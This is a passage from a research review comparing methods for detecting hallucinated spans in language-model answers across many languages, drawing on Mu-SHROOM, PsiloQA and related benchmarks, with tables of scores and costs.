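Even that overstates the loss, because nobody can know before the test which single system will be best in each language, so a developer has to pick one for all of them. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.61 on both IoU and correlation, and GPT-4o with an optimised prompt averaged 0.61 on IoU and 0.59 on correlation. The combination matched both systems on IoU, with an average of 0.61, and did better than either on correlation, with 0.64.

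### The cost in model calls

These methods multiply the price of checking an answer. The table counts language-model calls per answer and leaves out web searches.

| System | Calls that mark or judge spans | Other calls |
|---|---|---|
| Hikal and colleagues, one rotation | At least 4 | None |
| Hong and colleagues | 5 | 1 for keywords in some versions |
| Huang and colleagues | At least 5 | Varies by system |
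| Liu and Chen | 12 | About 3, for roles, search terms and the Wikipedia summary |
| Mitrović and colleagues | 18, or 12 without the weakest runs | None |

Mitrović and colleagues made 18 calls for each of about 1,500 test answers, or about 27,000 calls in total. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the number of calls does. At early 2025 prices, Liu and Chen paid about $10 per language with GPT-4o and $0.15 with DeepSeek-V3, so 12 runs with DeepSeek-V3 cost far less than one with GPT-4o.

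None of the teams measured how the scores change with the number of runs. If the runs were independent, the share of votes for a span that the detector marks half the time would have a standard error of 0.22 with five runs, 0.14 with 12 and 0.12 with 18. Going from five to 12 would help much more than going from 12 to 18. Runs of one model aren't independent, so the benefit of extra runs is smaller than these figures suggest. Mitrović and colleagues usually got a better correlation score after dropping a third of their runs.

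## Choice of model, and prompted against trained detectors

A developer could spend the money on one better model instead of paying for many calls and merging the results. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of model choice most cleanly, by giving three models the same search results in all 14 languages. The table shows the three models' average test scores, along with those of GPT-4o after automatic prompt optimisation.

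| Model | Prompt | Mean IoU | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | Hand-written | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hand-written | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | Optimised | 0.61 | 0.59 |

With the hand-written prompt, DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, had a higher IoU than GPT-4o in 12 languages, the same in French and a lower one in Swedish. Its average lead of 0.027 is about four standard errors. GPT-4o did no better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Optimising GPT-4o's prompt raised IoU by 0.024, almost as much as switching to R1. The team didn't optimise a prompt for R1, so it isn't known whether the two gains would add up.

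The prompt and the text supplied with it can matter much more than the choice of model. Three teams used GPT-4o-mini in all 14 languages. When Tufa and colleagues gave it only the question and answer, it averaged 0.45. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, reached 0.50 with their own simple prompt. With text from Perplexity, it averaged 0.57 for Tufa and colleagues and 0.58 for Huang and colleagues. The lowest and highest of these averages differ by 0.13, while replacing GPT-4o-mini with R1 added 0.03.

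The choice of model matters more when the candidates differ more in ability or the prompt suits one of them badly. NLP_CIMAT's Spanish prompt scored 0.27 with GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.52 with GPT-4o, and YNU-HPCC's Chinese scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 across models.

### Does reasoning help?

R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini both work through a problem in writing before they reply, but only R1 outperformed GPT-4o-mini on average, which replies directly. On the ten validation sets, with the same search results, R1 averaged an IoU of 0.59, GPT-4o-mini 0.55 and o3-mini 0.50. Compared with GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini scored lower in seven languages, by 0.15 in Hindi, and slightly higher in German, French and Chinese. The average gap between these two models is about two and a half standard errors.

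The validation sets are too small for choosing a model in a single language. In English, R1 scored 0.08 lower than GPT-4o-mini on the 50 validation answers but 0.01 higher on the test set.

These models differ in much besides reasoning, so a better test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Huang and Lane did this on their English benchmark and found that reasoning was the most important factor in how well prompting worked. It raised F1 from 0.425 to 0.498 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.298 to 0.442 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B did slightly better than GPT-5-mini without it.

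Training a model to reason about spans is harder. In reinforcement learning, a model generates various replies and receives a reward for good ones, and span F1 is an obvious choice of reward. *SOPO* (2026) argues that this single number has to reflect exact boundaries, complete coverage of the error, and the judgement that the text is false. A low reward doesn't show which of these went wrong. According to the paper, such training is also unstable and can make the reasoning grow uncontrollably long.

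There is little evidence on newer models, and nobody seems to have published scores for a leading 2026 model on all 14 languages of Mu-SHROOM. GPT-5.4-mini nearly tied with the older GPT-4o on ToolHACE, so a newer model isn't always better at marking spans. New Mu-SHROOM results also need caution because the organisers released the test labels after the competition. Newer models may have been trained on those labels, and developers can now choose prompts that happen to score well against them.

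### Model families in the competition

Vazquez and colleagues also compared submissions by model family, using the same method as for retrieval. The table shows how often a randomly chosen submission that used a given family would beat one that didn't.

| Family | Share of submissions | Wins on IoU | Wins on correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3% | 78% | 80% |
| Claude | 3.0% | 66% | 78% |
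| Qwen | 18.0% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT | 16.0% | 59% | 55% |
| XLM-R | 10.3% | 45% | 44% |
| BERT and similar | 12.1% | 42% | No clear difference |
| Llama | 12.3% | 35% | 29% |
| Flan-T5 | 5.8% | 27% | 30% |

These figures reflect differences between teams as well as between models. The DeepSeek row covers only 53 submissions, fewer than four complete sets of 14 languages. Four teams that tried DeepSeek models (UCSC, MSA, CCNU and YNU-HPCC) each came first in at least one language, so the DeepSeek results may owe a lot to those teams' search systems and prompts. In YNU-HPCC's Chinese test, DeepSeek V3 was the worst of the four models.

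The families are also broad. "Llama" includes the 405-billion-parameter model that helped AILS-NTUA win in Czech and Farsi, as well as much smaller models that other teams trained or probed. The table therefore doesn't show that a large Llama model is a poor choice.

The organisers found that prompt-based submissions matched the others on IoU but did slightly worse on correlation. They link this result to the 2024 task, where trained systems usually did better. The finding has the same weakness, though, because both the prompt-based and the other submissions include systems with a reference and systems without one.

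### Trained detectors with and without a reference

Tufa and colleagues compared their prompts with a trained detector in all 14 languages. The detector used XLM-R, a multilingual encoder. An encoder reads a whole text and can label each token, whereas a prompted model writes a reply. The trained detector's IoU averaged 0.26, compared with 0.45 for the weakest prompt and 0.57 for the best.

Chinese was the only language in which the encoder beat all three prompts, scoring 0.438 against the best prompt's 0.421. It scored below the mark-all baseline in every language, including Chinese. Its English IoU of 0.04 is about what a detector would get by marking nothing.

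The experiment provides little evidence about training in general because the encoder saw only the answer, without the question or any reference. It might learn that years are often wrong, but it couldn't check whether a museum opened in 1930 or 1932. It is also unclear where the training labels came from. The organisers released their training answers without labels, and Tufa and colleagues list 3,360 training answers without explaining how they were labelled. They describe their set-up as relatively simple.

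*ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* describes how Airbus's team generated training data for its detectors. The team took questions from an existing multilingual dataset, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write correct answers from Wikipedia passages, and then had it insert errors. This produced about 48,000 training examples, 12,000 for each of four languages. The team trained XLM-R to label tokens and the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to correct the answer. The table gives the IoU on the test set.

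| Detector | English | German | Spanish | French | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, trained, no passages | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Gemini, prompted, no passages | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| XLM-R, trained, one passage | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2, trained, with passages | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemini, prompted, with passages | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

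Providing passages improved the average score by 0.10 for XLM-R and 0.14 for Gemini. Both gains were larger than any average gap between trained and prompted detectors under the same conditions. XLM-R was limited to 512 tokens of input, so it received only the top passage, which may partly explain why it still scored lower.

Llama and Gemini tie on average, but Llama leads by 0.13 in French and trails by 0.14 in Spanish. Each gap is about five standard errors. Annotators marked nearly half of the French text and less than a fifth of the Spanish, so the gaps may simply reflect Llama marking more text than Gemini. The team doesn't report how much text either model marked.

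Other trained detectors also did well when they had outside text or plenty of training data. Deloitte's team came first in French, with an IoU of 0.64, using trained token classifiers that received web-search results. The SmurfCat team trained a Qwen model on synthetic data and finished in the top five in seven languages and the top ten in all 14. The team later published PsiloQA, a large synthetic dataset.

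### How PsiloQA compared the two approaches

*When Models Lie, We Learn*, published in October 2025, describes how the team built PsiloQA in the same 14 languages as Mu-SHROOM:

1. GPT-4o read a Wikipedia passage and wrote three questions of different difficulty, each with a correct answer.
2. Open models with at most nine billion parameters answered the questions without seeing the passage.
3. GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and the correct answer, then copied it with tags around anything inconsistent.
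4. Programs removed faulty copies, and another language model filtered out subjective questions, incomplete questions and refusals to answer.

The errors are genuine mistakes by language models, unlike those that Airbus's team had Gemini insert. The dataset has 63,792 answers for training, 3,355 for validation and 2,897 for testing. It includes nearly 23,000 examples in English but only about 1,500 in German. About a fifth of the answers contain no marked error, whereas nearly every Mu-SHROOM answer has one. Labelling the answers with GPT-4o cost an estimated $535, or less than a cent per answer.

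The team trained two encoders on these labels, the multilingual mmBERT and ModernBERT, which was pretrained mostly on English. Both took the passage, question and answer as input. The encoders competed with two systems that used language models without training them for the task.

In the first method, the team used a few-shot prompt to have Qwen2.5-32B act as an "objective error detector" and put tags around wrong words in a copy of the answer, using the passage as a guide. They translated the prompt into each language and added three random examples in that language. In the second method, FActScore, GPT-4o split the answer into facts and checked each against the passage. A program then scored every token by how often it appeared in unsupported facts.

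The results in the table are averages over the 14 languages. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks hallucinated characters above the rest. LettuceDetect is an encoder that other researchers trained on RAGTruth's English data, and Focus uses a language model's word probabilities.

| Detector | Trained on PsiloQA | Mean IoU | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| mmBERT | Yes | 0.62 | 0.75 |
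| ModernBERT | Yes | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, three examples | No | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| LettuceDetect | No | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Focus | No | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o | No | 0.24 | 0.60 |

mmBERT had a higher IoU than the prompted Qwen model in every language, though by only 0.02 in Czech. LettuceDetect, also a trained encoder, did no better than Qwen, which contradicts the team's conclusion that trained encoders are consistently better than approaches based on language models. mmBERT's advantage therefore came from training on PsiloQA in particular.

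The prompted systems in the comparison were also weak. FActScore has to identify which words express a false fact. UCSC's knowledge-graph system failed at the same step, and the two had similarly low scores. Qwen's German result is odd because it had the highest average precision of all the methods but the lowest IoU. A detector that ranks text so well should overlap better with the labels. Faulty copies of the answer may have lowered its IoU, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

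### Labels written by GPT-4o

GPT-4o produced the labels for both training and testing, so a high score means that a detector marks what GPT-4o would mark. The encoders learned its labelling patterns from more than 60,000 answers, including where it starts a span and how it treats extra details, while Qwen was given only three examples.

The museum answer gives the wrong year and adds that entry is free. GPT-4o was instructed to mark new information only if it relates to the topic of the question, and whether ticket prices relate to a question about the opening year is debatable. If GPT-4o usually leaves such details unmarked, an encoder can learn to do the same. Qwen was prompted to mark words that don't match the passage, so it could lose points for marking the free entry without having made a mistake. The encoders can also learn GPT-4o's systematic errors, which then count as correct on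 the test set.

GPT-4o's labels are fairly good, at least in English, where they had an IoU of 0.71 with the combined marks of three people. The team didn't repeat this check in the other 13 languages and acknowledges that GPT-4o's ability varies between them. The team suggests combining labels from several models in future.

Comparing GPT-4o with trained detectors on this test set would not show which approach is better, because GPT-4o produced the labels. Given the labelling prompt and the same inputs, it would largely reproduce them.

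### The trained encoder on Mu-SHROOM

Mu-SHROOM is a fairer test because people labelled it. The PsiloQA team ran mmBERT on Mu-SHROOM's test set without further training. The table below compares mmBERT's IoU with the scores Huang and colleagues reported for GPT-4o-mini and R1 when given search results and the hand-written prompt. Languages are in order of mmBERT's lead over GPT-4o-mini.

| Language | Mark-all | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | DeepSeek-R1, prompted | mmBERT, trained |
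|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Arabic | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| German | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Hindi | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| French | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Spanish | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Catalan | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Italian | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
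| Czech | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Finnish | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Basque | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Swedish | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Trained encoders no longer have the large lead they had on PsiloQA's own test set. On average, mmBERT is level with GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 behind R1. That is still impressive for a model with 307 million parameters, which developers can run cheaply on their own hardware. It also shows that Tufa and colleagues' poor result was due more to their set-up than to encoders.

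The comparison isn't exact, because the systems may have had different reference texts. If mmBERT received the annotators' Wikipedia pages, which are now public, it had an advantage over models that relied on a web search. The PsiloQA paper reports that its training answers came from the models that produced Mu-SHROOM's answers, so mmBERT may also have learned the kinds of mistakes those models make.

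mmBERT scored below the mark-all baseline in Swedish and Chinese. These two languages and Finnish have the largest shares of hallucinated text, whereas most spans in PsiloQA have fewer than five words. An encoder trained on short spans may mark too little when most of an answer is wrong.

Training on all the languages together helped considerably. Encoders each trained on one PsiloQA language averaged only 0.46 on Mu-SHROOM. With joint training, the score for German, which had the least training data, rose from 0.38 to 0.64. The English score barely changed, and the Finnish score fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

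In English, individual annotators score about the same as these detectors. *Mycelium* compared each official English annotator's marks with the majority of the other annotators and found an average IoU of 0.56. GPT-4o-mini, R1 and mmBERT scored between 0.56 and 0.58, and the best entry in the competition scored 0.65. The targets differ slightly, because the detectors were compared with the majority of the full panel. The best detectors therefore match the panel's majority at least as well as a typical member does. As in UCSC's comparison with its own annotators, this doesn't mean they are more accurate about the facts.

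### Text unlike the training data

A trained detector can lose its advantage on a different kind of text. Huang and Lane tested four trained detectors and a prompted GPT-5-mini on six English tasks, including question answering, summarisation and translation. The table gives the average span F1 over the tasks and each detector's best and worst task.

| Detector | Mean F1 | Best task | Worst task |
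|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, trained | 0.518 | 0.865 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.498 | 0.603 | 0.402 |
| LettuceDetect, trained | 0.482 | 0.833 | 0.198 |
| FAVA, trained | 0.381 | 0.696 | 0.243 |
| PsiloQA, trained | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.072 |

The RAGTruth detector has the highest average because it does well on tasks like those in its training data. On open questions, biographies and translation, which the RAGTruth dataset doesn't cover, it averages 0.37, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5-mini, the prompted model. GPT-5-mini never leads by a wide margin on the tasks that resemble RAGTruth's, but it isn't very weak on any task.

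The PsiloQA detector in this comparison uses ModernBERT, so mmBERT might do better. The detector tends to mark too much, whereas mmBERT's low scores in Swedish and Chinese are probably due to marking too little. Both problems would make sense if the encoders have learned a typical amount of text to mark and don't adjust it enough.

A trained encoder is a strong, cheap option for a developer who has plenty of labelled text similar to the text being checked. Prompting is safer when the text varies or there are no suitable labels.

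### Methods that don't ask a model to mark spans

Some detectors look for signs of error without asking a model to point them out. Wastl and colleagues compared the answer being checked with many fresh answers to the same question. If the answer says a museum opened in 1932 and most of the fresh ones say 1930, then 1932 may be wrong. A program aligns each token with its closest match in every fresh answer and takes the median similarity. It marks the token if the median is below a threshold that the team set using labelled answers.

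When GPT-4o-mini wrote the fresh answers, the method averaged an IoU of 0.45 over the 14 languages, against 0.51 for the team's better prompt with the same model. The method beat that prompt in Finnish (0.60 against 0.54) and French (0.57 against 0.49). Wastl and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini can answer correctly in these languages but is less able to locate the errors. This fits Tufa and colleagues' finding that Finnish and French were among the three languages that gained most when the model answered first.

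Fresh answers from the original answering model worked less well, averaging 0.37, because a model can repeat the same wrong date every time. The method did better on answers from models with more than eight billion parameters, where it usually beat prompting in the languages the team examined. It needs a threshold for each answering model, which was a particular problem in the four languages without validation data.

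*Ask a Local* instead measures each word's surprisal, or how improbable it is, under small models that specialise in different languages. For example, the false statement that Philip II was Spain's last Habsburg king should have higher surprisal under a Spanish model than under the others. The method needs no reference or training, but its average IoU of 0.31 is below the mark-all baseline of 0.34, and it beats that baseline only in Catalan, Farsi, Italian and Spanish. Surprisal does carry some information about where the errors are, as the average correlation score of 0.26 shows.

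A third approach examines a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, trained a classifier on these numbers. The classifier judges whole answers, so it can't show which words are wrong. They measured how often it scored a hallucinated answer higher than a sound one; guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time. With Mistral-7B on the HaluEval benchmark, the classifier did so 98 per cent of the time in English, 96 in French, 89 in Bangla and 79 in Amharic.

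The data in languages other than English was machine-translated from the English data, so the test doesn't include errors that models make when they write in Bangla or Amharic. The results on a second benchmark, TriviaQA, may also be too high, because its correct answers came from the original dataset while a small language model wrote all the wrong ones. The classifier could have learned to recognise that model's style. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which rules out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

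## High-resource and low-resource languages compared

In the official Mu-SHROOM results from Vazquez and colleagues, detectors did not do best in English and worst in Basque, even though language models have far more English text than Basque text to learn from.

In the table, the mean covers every team that entered a language. The lead is the best team's IoU minus the mark-all baseline. The last column gives the lead as a share of the largest possible lead, which is 1 minus the baseline.

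| Language | Mean IoU | Best IoU | Mark-all | Lead | Share of possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi | 0.43 | 0.711 | 0.203 | 0.508 | 64% |
| Italian | 0.51 | 0.787 | 0.283 | 0.505 | 70% |
| Catalan | 0.49 | 0.721 | 0.242 | 0.479 | 63% |
| Hindi | 0.50 | 0.747 | 0.271 | 0.476 | 65% |
| Spanish | 0.31 | 0.531 | 0.185 | 0.346 | 42% |
| Arabic | 0.42 | 0.670 | 0.361 | 0.309 | 48% |
| English | 0.40 | 0.651 | 0.349 | 0.302 | 46% |
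| Czech | 0.37 | 0.543 | 0.263 | 0.280 | 38% |
| German | 0.44 | 0.624 | 0.345 | 0.279 | 43% |
| Basque | 0.44 | 0.613 | 0.367 | 0.246 | 39% |
| French | 0.44 | 0.647 | 0.454 | 0.193 | 35% |
| Finnish | 0.48 | 0.648 | 0.486 | 0.163 | 32% |
| Swedish | 0.43 | 0.642 | 0.537 | 0.105 | 23% |
| Chinese | 0.37 | 0.554 | 0.477 | 0.077 | 15% |

Italian and Hindi have the highest means, and Spanish has the lowest. The best Farsi score is higher than the best English one, although 41 teams tried English and only 23 tried Farsi. The 0.06 difference between those two scores could be luck, since it is only about 1.3 standard errors if IoU varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.35. The best Italian and Spanish scores differ by more than six standard errors, so some of these test sets are harder than others.

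Grouping the languages by Karkani and colleagues' labels doesn't support the expectation either. With English counted as high-resource, the best scores average 0.63 in both groups. The average lead is 0.26 for the low-resource group and 0.30 for the high-resource group, but without Italian the high-resource average drops to 0.25, slightly below the low-resource one.

The means also depend on which teams took part, since English attracted many teams that entered few other languages. Among the 19 teams that entered all 14 languages, the English mean is 0.46 instead of 0.40, which moves English from 11th place to ninth. Italian is still first, at 0.57, and Spanish is still last, at 0.35.

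### The share of hallucinated text

How hard a language looks depends considerably on whether scores are compared with a baseline that marks every character. The best Swedish score is nearly as high as the best English one, but the baseline scores 0.54 in Swedish. Spanish has the lowest mean score, yet 25 of 32 teams beat the baseline there, compared with only six of 26 in Chinese.

The lead favours languages with a low baseline, though. A detector could lead by at most 0.46 in Swedish, compared with 0.81 in Spanish. Across the 14 languages, the lead has a correlation of −0.86 with the baseline, whereas the best IoU hardly varies with it (−0.18). Ranking languages by lead therefore largely ranks them by how little of their text was wrong. Dividing by the largest possible lead removes some of this advantage and moves Spanish from fifth to eighth, but Swedish and Chinese stay at the bottom.

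The share of answers without a gold span also matters. It is 13 per cent in the Czech test set, 9 per cent in the Spanish and 8 per cent in the Catalan, but the Farsi, Finnish, French, Hindi and Italian test sets have no such answers.

If every team had scored 0 on all of these answers, the mean over the remaining ones would be about 0.43 in Czech instead of 0.37, and 0.34 in Spanish instead of 0.31. These differences are the most that such answers could explain. Czech would rise to the level of Farsi, but Spanish would still be last. In most of the Spanish cases, some annotators had marked text without reaching a majority, so part of the problem there is disagreement between annotators.

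### Different questions and different answering models

Vazquez and colleagues put one person who knew the language in charge of each dataset, and the questions differ from language to language. The Czech questions come from Wikipedia pages that have no equivalent in any other language. Models are less likely to have learned such local facts, and English sources are less likely to cover them. This fits the low Czech scores. It also fits Tufa and colleagues' finding that replacing the model's own answer with a search-based reference helped more in Czech than in any other language. But local questions can evidently be easy, since most of the Hindi items also have no equivalent in other languages and Hindi scores are among the highest.

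The Chinese set also repeats some questions, with answers from different models or settings, so one hard question can count several times.

The next table shows other differences between the test sets, sorted by mean IoU. "Largest model" is the share of answers that came from the model that produced the most. "Agreement" is the amount of text the average annotator marked, as a share of the text marked by at least one annotator. The last column gives the correlation between agreement and detectors' IoU on individual answers.

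| Language | Largest model | Annotator agreement | Correlation with IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 60% | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Hindi | 85% | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Catalan | 39% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Finnish | 56% | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| German | 50% | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| French | 33% | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Basque | 77% | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Swedish | 76% | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Farsi | 38% | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Arabic | 57% | 0.76 | 0.24 |
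| English | 35% | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Chinese | 45% | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Czech | 56% | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Spanish | 41% | 0.51 | 0.35 |

One model, ProjectIndus, wrote 128 of the 150 Hindi test answers (85 per cent) and 44 of the 50 validation answers. Teams that tuned their detectors on the Hindi validation set were therefore using nearly the same kind of text as the test answers, and a Hindi score mainly measures how well a detector finds ProjectIndus's mistakes.

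Getting most answers from one model doesn't by itself produce high scores. Basque and Swedish also got over three quarters of their answers from one model each, but their leads are only 0.25 and 0.11. The kind of mistake the model makes may matter. A wrong name or date is a short, clear span to mark, but a long stretch of rambling text has no obvious boundary.

The released data name the model that wrote each answer, which would allow a partial check. Llama 3 8B wrote 76 answers in Basque, 56 in Czech, 45 in Spanish, 27 in Catalan and 7 in Hindi. Comparing detectors on these answers alone would hold the answering model constant, but not the questions or the quality of the answers, since the same model may write much worse Basque than Spanish.

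### Annotators and their agreement

Annotator agreement tracks the mean scores more closely than anything else in these data. Across the 14 languages, its correlation with mean IoU is 0.81, compared with 0.10 for the mark-all baseline. This may be because consistent labels are easier for a detector to reproduce, or because obvious errors are easy for both people and detectors to mark. In the second case, high agreement would reflect an easy test set rather than cause the high scores.

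The correlations on individual answers are much lower, from 0.16 in Italian to 0.37 in Chinese. Vazquez and colleagues conclude that agreement affects success but that other factors are also important. These low values don't rule out a large effect on the language averages, because the calculation seems to use the scores of many submissions, good and bad, on each answer. The differences between submissions add noise that largely cancels out in an average.

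Agreement also depends on how the organisers ran the annotation. In most languages, the same three people labelled every answer after a briefing. For English and Chinese, large pools of people each labelled about 20 answers without a briefing. Six people labelled each Spanish test answer. Larger panels lower the agreement figure because text marked by only one person counts as one-third agreement on a panel of three but one-twelfth on a panel of twelve.

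The organisers checked this by drawing smaller panels at random from the same annotations. Agreement rose, but not enough to explain the whole difference. The organisers suggest that the working conditions may have mattered, or that hallucinations in higher-resource languages are different. The first possibility is more worrying for a comparison of languages, because English, Spanish and Chinese, which have enormous amounts of text, are also the three with the unusual panels. Their low means may be due more to the annotation than to the detectors. But leaving them out hardly changes the correlation between agreement and mean IoU, which is 0.78 in the other 11 languages.

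### Why the detector's command of the language stays hidden

With only 14 languages that differ in at least five ways, no calculation can separate the effect of the detector's ability in a language from the effects of the other factors. Some of these factors may work against each other. The answering model is usually weak too in languages with little text, and its cruder mistakes may be easier to catch. A detector could process Basque poorly and still score decently on it because the answers contain more obvious errors.

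Mu-SHROOM also has few languages that are short of text. For each language, the organisers needed at least 100 suitable Wikipedia pages and an open model that could answer in it, which excludes most of the world's languages. Farsi, Czech, Finnish and Swedish have much less text than English but still a great deal, and only Basque is close to low-resource. Even if detector performance doesn't vary with the amount of text across these 14 languages, that is no evidence that detectors will work in isiZulu.

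A parallel test set would help with most of these problems. It would contain the same questions and answers in every language, with the same factual errors, and equal-sized panels of annotators would follow the same instructions. Differences in a detector's scores would then come mainly from the language. Comparing scores answer by answer would also remove much of the noise from some questions being harder than others, so a smaller set would be enough.

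Translation introduces its own errors. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* gives the example of the company name Future Shop, which some translation models turned into the Hindi for "shop of the future". A detector might reasonably mark that name as wrong. About 90 per cent of the study's final translations were correct when checked. A translated set also favours topics that English speakers ask about, and the errors in it aren't ones a model would naturally make in the other language.

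That study asked the same short factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, four models answered on average 77 per cent correctly in English and about 26 per cent in Urdu, a relative drop of 66 per cent. The detectors, small classifiers trained on the models' internal states, ranked a wrong answer above a right one 79 per cent of the time in English and about 70 per cent in Urdu, a relative drop of only 11 per cent.

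Comparing the two percentages makes the detectors look more robust than they are, because a detector can score 50 per cent by guessing, while guessing the capital of a county scores almost nothing. The detectors' advantage over guessing shrank from 29 points to about 20, a loss of nearly a third, though this is still smaller than the fall in answer accuracy. The classifiers also needed training data in the language itself. When the team trained a version on English alone, the ranking score in Urdu fell by 35 per cent, to the level of guessing.

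### Four South African languages

*Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison with low-resource languages. It uses parallel pages from South Africa's government services website in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted matching facts from each pair of pages, then changed one detail (a date or period, a person or organisation, a number, or a place) in both languages. For example, it changed the deadline for claiming unemployment benefit from six months to two years.

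Each language has 3,500 statements, half of them true. The task is to label a whole statement as true or false, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a detector can mark which words are wrong. Two people per language checked 500 pairs and found that 96 per cent of the false statements had the same change in both languages.

Four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters judged the statements using a zero-shot prompt. The table gives their F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row shows the average when the prompt also contained relevant facts from a database.

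| Model | English | isiXhosa | isiZulu | Sesotho | Sepedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| Aya-101 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| T0++ | 76.2 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 62.3 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 59.2 | 55.4 | 53.4 | 51.2 |
| Mean | 78.3 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 64.5 | 62.2 |
| Mean with facts | 83.5 | 79.8 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 75.0 |

Every model did worse in every South African language than in English, a pattern not found in Mu-SHROOM. The statements and errors match across languages, so differences in the questions or answering models can't explain the gap. The extra mistakes were mostly missed errors. The models missed 22 per cent of the false statements they had caught in English, but wrongly rejected only 5 per cent of the true ones they had accepted in English. If this carries over to spans, a detector in these languages will leave errors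 unmarked more often than it marks correct text.

Gemma 3's F1 for marking wrong numbers was 6 points lower in the South African languages than in English, but for wrong people and organisations it was 16 points lower. Numbers often look the same in all five languages, while the names of government departments differ.

Supplying the models with facts halved the average gap to English, from 12.6 points to 6.4. (Ralethe and Buys put the reduction at 59 per cent, more than their F1 scores imply.) Much of the gap therefore seems to come from facts that the models can't recall in the language but a reference can supply. Ralethe and Buys call this an idealised test, since a real search would sometimes return the wrong facts or none.

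The benchmark has weak points. Some altered statements may still be true. For example, changing "Pretoria" to "Durban" in "offices in Pretoria process social grant applications" makes the sentence false only if Durban has no such office. All the errors are artificial, and the models tested are small. A leading model of 2026 might have a much smaller gap, but these results can't show whether it does.

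### Hindi in last place

*Halluverse-M3* covers English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and is also largely parallel. To build it, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) translated English answers and dialogue summaries with Google Translate and had native speakers remove bad translations. GPT-4o then inserted one error into each text: a wrong name, a wrong relation such as the order of two events, or a wholly unsupported statement.

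The models received the original text and an altered version, and had to label the error as one of three types. This differs considerably from detection, since the prompt supplies the correct version, every altered text contains an error, and the models don't mark spans. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 models in per cent and the annotators' agreement on the labels, measured with Cohen's kappa.

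| Language | Answers | Summaries | Annotators' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.2 | 70.2 | 0.83 |
| Arabic | 75.4 | 65.9 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 74.7 | 64.7 | 0.76 |
| Hindi | 71.3 | 61.2 | 0.74 |

All 14 models did best in English and worst in Hindi. GPT-4o scored highest in every column, with 88.6 per cent for English answers and 81.2 per cent for Hindi ones, but it had also written the errors used in the test. Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest that the gap between English and Hindi in summaries reflects how much training text the models had in each language.

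Annotator agreement falls in the same order as model accuracy, so noisier labels could explain part of the gap here too. The Hindi texts were also of lower quality. The inserted errors often broke the grammar in Hindi and Turkish, and the team had to discard more of those texts, so the four sets no longer match exactly.

Hindi has the lowest accuracy on this benchmark and the second-highest mean in Mu-SHROOM. The tasks differ a lot, but the contrast suggests that one test set is not enough to judge whether a language is easy or hard for detectors.

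### Shared tasks after Mu-SHROOM

The next round of the SHROOM series, SHROOM-CAP, moved in 2025 to questions about scientific papers. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025) describes its dataset of 900 questions and over 7,000 answers from 16 models. The dataset covers English, French, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, and adds Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Telugu. These four are closer to the languages that Mu-SHROOM lacks, but each answer has only one yes-or-no label for factual errors and another for fluency. Teams had no training data in the four new languages and, according to *"AGI" team at SHROOM-CAP* (2025), only 724 labelled answers in the other five.

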